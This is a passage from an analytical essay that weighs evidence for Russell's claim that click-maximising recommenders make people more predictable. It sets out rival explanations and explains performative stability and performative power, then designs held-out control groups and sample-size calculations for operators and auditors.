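People can also become easier to model without becoming more alike. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every experimental group felt closer to the language model and told it more about themselves over repeated sessions. Someone who reveals more is easier to predict even if their habits stay the same, so more accurate predictions after months of conversation would be weak evidence of steering.

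### Other explanations for the findings

Each result has at least one plausible cause that has nothing to do with a preference for predictable people.

| Finding | Rival causes |
|---|---|
| Spotify listeners played fewer categories | Recommendations designed to increase listening; a closer match to existing tastes; the convenience of choosing from a shelf |
| Netflix subscribers played more titles | Less popularity bias; recommendations designed to increase engagement |
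| Assisted texts were more alike | Uniform model output; the convenience of accepting suggestions |
| Students' ideas remained alike | Memories of uniform model output; a habit of settling for convenient answers |
| Code became more alike in wording | Uniform model output; the convenience of ready-made code |

Researchers can test some of these explanations directly. For example, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) varied participants' incentives to produce diverse work, which helps show how much convenience matters.

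None of these studies isolates a preference for well-modelled users, and no published field study appears to have done so. The writing experiments compare people with and without a language model, so they can't separate the effects of its training objective from those of its style. The Netflix trial combined many improvements. To isolate the preference, a platform would have to run the same recommender with different values of λ on randomly chosen users.

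### Russell's prediction

Russell expects algorithms that maximise clicks to make people more predictable. For this to happen, predictable people must click more, and the algorithm must optimise over a long enough period to benefit from changing them. Training must also produce a strategy that changes real people. The field experiments mostly provide evidence about whether people changed, and none measured how predictable users became.

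The Spotify result gives Russell at most limited support. Someone who listens to fewer categories is usually easier to predict, but the recommendations were fixed in advance and the effect faded. At Netflix, a recommender built to increase engagement led people to play more titles, which seems to count against him. The share of sessions that began with a recommended title also rose by 0.5%, perhaps because the recommender learned more about its subscribers or because they came to rely on it more.

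*Reactive Writers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that AI suggestions make people's language more predictable. This finding is about text people write while seeing the suggestions, so it is much weaker than Russell's claim that the people themselves change.

Russell's argument is a reasonable prediction about what optimisation rewards, but nobody has confirmed it on a real platform. The evidence doesn't refute it either. Sixty days may be too short for tastes to change, and many of the Netflix subscribers in both groups had probably used its recommender for years.

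### What an operator can monitor

Routine retraining won't reveal the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. They compare this to an echo chamber because the operator never sees a reason in the new data to change the model. If Maya's recommender had become stable while showing her mostly thrillers, retraining it on her recent clicks would keep producing a model that recommends thrillers.

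The operator therefore needs a randomly chosen held-out group whose recommendations come from a different system. To test an uncertainty penalty, this group could get the same recommender with λ set to zero. The risk of doing so is tolerable for videos but not for medical treatment. Another group could get random recommendations from a list of harmless options, to show how much narrowing any recommender causes.

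*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes changes that a model causes from changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. A held-out group helps separate the two. If a hit thriller narrows everyone's viewing for a month, it affects both the held-out users and the rest, so comparing the two groups mostly removes its effect.

Each group needs its own model, trained only on that group's logs. Otherwise, the recommender would learn from the narrowed viewers and pass some of the effect on to the held-out group. Users should also be randomly assigned to new groups. Spotify reused the same groups across experiments, so differences from one trial could have carried into the next.

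The operator should then track how varied each person's choices are and how much choices differ between people, comparing equal numbers of choices and counting genres as well as titles. After several months, a withdrawal period can show whether any difference lasts.

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how easily someone could misread a withdrawal period. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign of videos in which celebrities urged late-night users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% instead, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender learned from the campaign that many users liked celebrity videos, and kept showing those users more of them.

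An auditor who looked only at behaviour might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's habits. During a withdrawal period, both groups should therefore get recommendations that don't depend on their earlier behaviour, such as the catalogue in random order. The operator can then also test Russell's prediction directly, by training the same kind of model separately on equal numbers of choices from each group and comparing how accurately each model predicts its own group's new choices. If the exposed group's choices are predicted better, exposure has probably made those people more predictable.

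### Inferring influence from display positions

An auditor can estimate some of a platform's power over its users even without a long trial. Hardt and colleagues proposed doing this by measuring how display position affects clicks. Their measure, performative power, depends on the platform's most influential action, so the effect of reordering a list gives a lower bound on the platform's power over clicks.

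Suppose 12% of viewers click on a video in first place and 7% click on it in second place. If the order was random, the platform can change that video's click rate by at least 5 percentage points just by moving it. Without random ordering, the comparison would be misleading, because platforms put the videos they expect to do best at the top. An auditor who can't randomise the order could look for near-ties in the ranking scores, where small accidents decide which video comes first.

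This is better evidence of influence than the share of viewing that starts from recommendations. Aridor and colleagues put that share at about 80% of hours on Netflix, but subscribers might have searched for many of the same titles anyway.

The position effect measures power over immediate clicks, which can be large even if tastes never change. To measure power over tastes, the operator would have to move some genres up the list for a random group over several months, then compare what that group and a control group choose from the same neutral list.

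### How many people the test needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall of 0.02 in the average entropy of people's categories. The Spotify results imply an average of about 0.62 in the control group, with a standard deviation of about 0.48, so this would be a fall of about 3%. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, each of two equal groups needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.48² / 0.02² ≈ 9,000 people.

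The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. If the exposed group has millions of people, the operator knows its average almost exactly, and about 4,500 held-out people are enough. If only 60% of held-out people use the service enough to be measured, the operator should start by holding out 7,500.

Data from before the trial can reduce these sample sizes. If people's earlier entropy correlates at 0.7 with their later entropy, adjusting for the earlier measure removes 49% of the variance. The operator then needs only about 2,300 held-out people with usable data.

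Detecting the effect that remains after withdrawal takes many more people. If 40% of the fall persists, the difference is 0.008, and the required sample grows by a factor of (0.02/0.008)², or 6.25. Without the adjustment, that means about 56,000 people in each of two equal groups.

The same formula shows why the experiment with 61 students needs repeating. With 30 people per group and one score per person, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.72 standard deviations, which is more than twice the average effect in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis.

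A company with 200 care robots couldn't recruit enough residents to detect a 3% fall this way. It could measure each resident's choices many times before and after the robot arrives, which would reduce the noise in each person's score. But it would still need a comparison group, because residents' habits may also change with age or illness.
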